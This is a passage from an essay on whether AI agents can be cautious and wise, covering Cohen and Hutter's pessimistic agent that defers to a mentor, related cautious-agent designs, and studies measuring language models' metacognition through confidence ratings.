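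A mentor can also free an agent from a dogmatic prior. The agent that was 99 per cent sure of ruin outside its room would stay inside out of pessimism. But suppose that it expects the mentor to open the door, and that opening the door brings the full reward if there is no trap. With the same random margin, it would hand control to the mentor about once every 200 steps. Once the mentor had opened the door without disaster, the agent would drop its belief in the trap.

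The agent does all of this by optimising. It chooses the option with the best worst case and follows a formula for asking. It behaves much as Daphne, the cardiologist, did when she consulted a colleague who knew more about her patient. This shows that calculation can make an agent cautious and willing to defer.

It is a weaker counterexample to the need for wisdom. The proofs assume that the true world is among the agent's models. Cohen and Hutter can make this assumption nearly harmless by including roughly every model a computer could run, but then the calculation becomes intractable. A practical agent would have a shorter list, and its rule, like the other worst-case rules, cannot guard against a danger missing from that list.

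Someone also has to choose β and the mentor. Extreme pessimism can do more harm than good, as it did in an earlier experiment by Chris Gaskett that Cohen and Hutter cite. A foolish mentor is also a problem, because the agent is only certain to do as well as the mentor. And if a town has never built a sea wall, an agent that avoids anything unprecedented leaves the decision to the mentor, who then needs whatever judgement the agent lacks.

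Later designs produce caution in different ways. The agent in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) maximises ordinary expected value nearly all the time, but it counts novelty against an action and sometimes lets a mentor act. The agents in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) leave some uncertainty without probabilities and apply a worst-case rule to it. As in the dispute between Gigerenzer and his Bayesian critics, designers can get similar caution from a suitable prior or from a different decision rule.

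*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) assumes that an action is probably safe if the mentor has called it safe in a similar situation. The agent uses this assumption, rather than Bayesian inference, to decide when to ask. Similarity is much easier to compute than a prior over every possible world, but relying on it is dangerous when the unfamiliar mushroom looks almost exactly like the ones the mentor approved.

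### Whether models know when they are wrong

Cohen and Hutter's agent follows a built-in rule for requesting help. Most language models have no such rule, so researchers have to test how well the models detect their own limits.

Johnson and colleagues believe that AI systems "particularly struggle" with the metacognition that wisdom requires, though they accept that machines have some. For instance, language models can sort mathematics problems by the method that solves them and can tell, on easier problems, whether a step led in the right direction. Some can decide when to stop searching for an answer. Johnson and colleagues think the weakness is in handling several viewpoints on a problem that has no single correct answer.

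They propose tests of wisdom, training in wise reasoning, and changes to how AI systems are built. Some of the methods they review already exist. Asking a model "could you be wrong?" leads it to produce evidence of its possible errors and biases. Another method adds a component that checks the model's work. A system called EXAR assesses a model's answers and uses the assessments to train it further.

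Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, tested whether three language models (GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508) could tell their right answers from their wrong ones. Each model judged thousands of sentences on whether they were positive or negative, whether they came from speech or writing, and whether someone might have removed a "the". After every answer, the model rated its confidence on a five-point scale.

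A model that is better at the task has more information to base its confidence on, so checking only whether confidence is higher for right answers would be misleading. Servajean and Servajean therefore used two measures. The first, d′, measures how well a model distinguishes the two kinds of sentence. The second, meta-d′, is the d′ that an ideal judge of its own answers would need to produce the same confidence ratings. If d′ is 2 and meta-d′ is 1.5, the ratio of meta-d′ to d′ is 0.75, which means that the ratings reflect only some of the available information. A ratio of 1 would mean that they reflect all of it.

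Every model had a meta-d′/d′ ratio above 0.5 on every task, and some came close to 1, but none reached it. On the missing-word task, GPT-5 had more than twice the d′ of either of the other models, but its ratio was not clearly higher. So a model can be much better at a task without making better use of the information it has when it judges its own answers. But if two models have the same ratio and one has twice the d′, it also has twice the meta-d′, so it is still better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

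In a second experiment, the researchers told the models that one of the two answers carried a high risk. All three adjusted their decisions to fit the risk. This is evidence that they can act on uncertainty as well as report it.

Even models that are no longer the most capable therefore show metacognition on simple questions with right answers. Johnson and colleagues may still be right, because they distinguish this kind of self-checking from the handling of viewpoints. The distinction is fair, but it makes their claim hard to test, because someone has to judge whether a model has balanced the viewpoints well. Tests of human wisdom already show how easily judges reward an answer for sounding humble.

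The researchers also told the models where the risk lay, which nobody did for the climatologist. They could set a harder test by giving a model her original table, asking which wall to build and checking whether its reply raised the question of where the rain would go. Even that might be too easy, since engineers may well have written about the problem and their writing may have been in the model's training data.

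Ji, Grossmann and Karimi (2026), in *Metacognition Should Be the Scientific Framework for Bounded and Effective Self-Governance*, add that monitoring counts as metacognition only if a system can use it, for example to look for more evidence or decline to answer. They describe models' ability to correct themselves as fragile and often dependent on prompts or outside checks. Grossmann and Karimi also worked on the article with Johnson, so this view is not independent of that article.

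Astra's results give their view some support. At the highest reasoning effort, it scored 62.7 per cent when it had to decide what to write down for later, and 98.6 per cent when the software preserved its reasoning. Some of the gap could come from Astra misjudging what it would need to remember, which is a failure to manage its own thinking. But notes may also simply hold less than the full reasoning.
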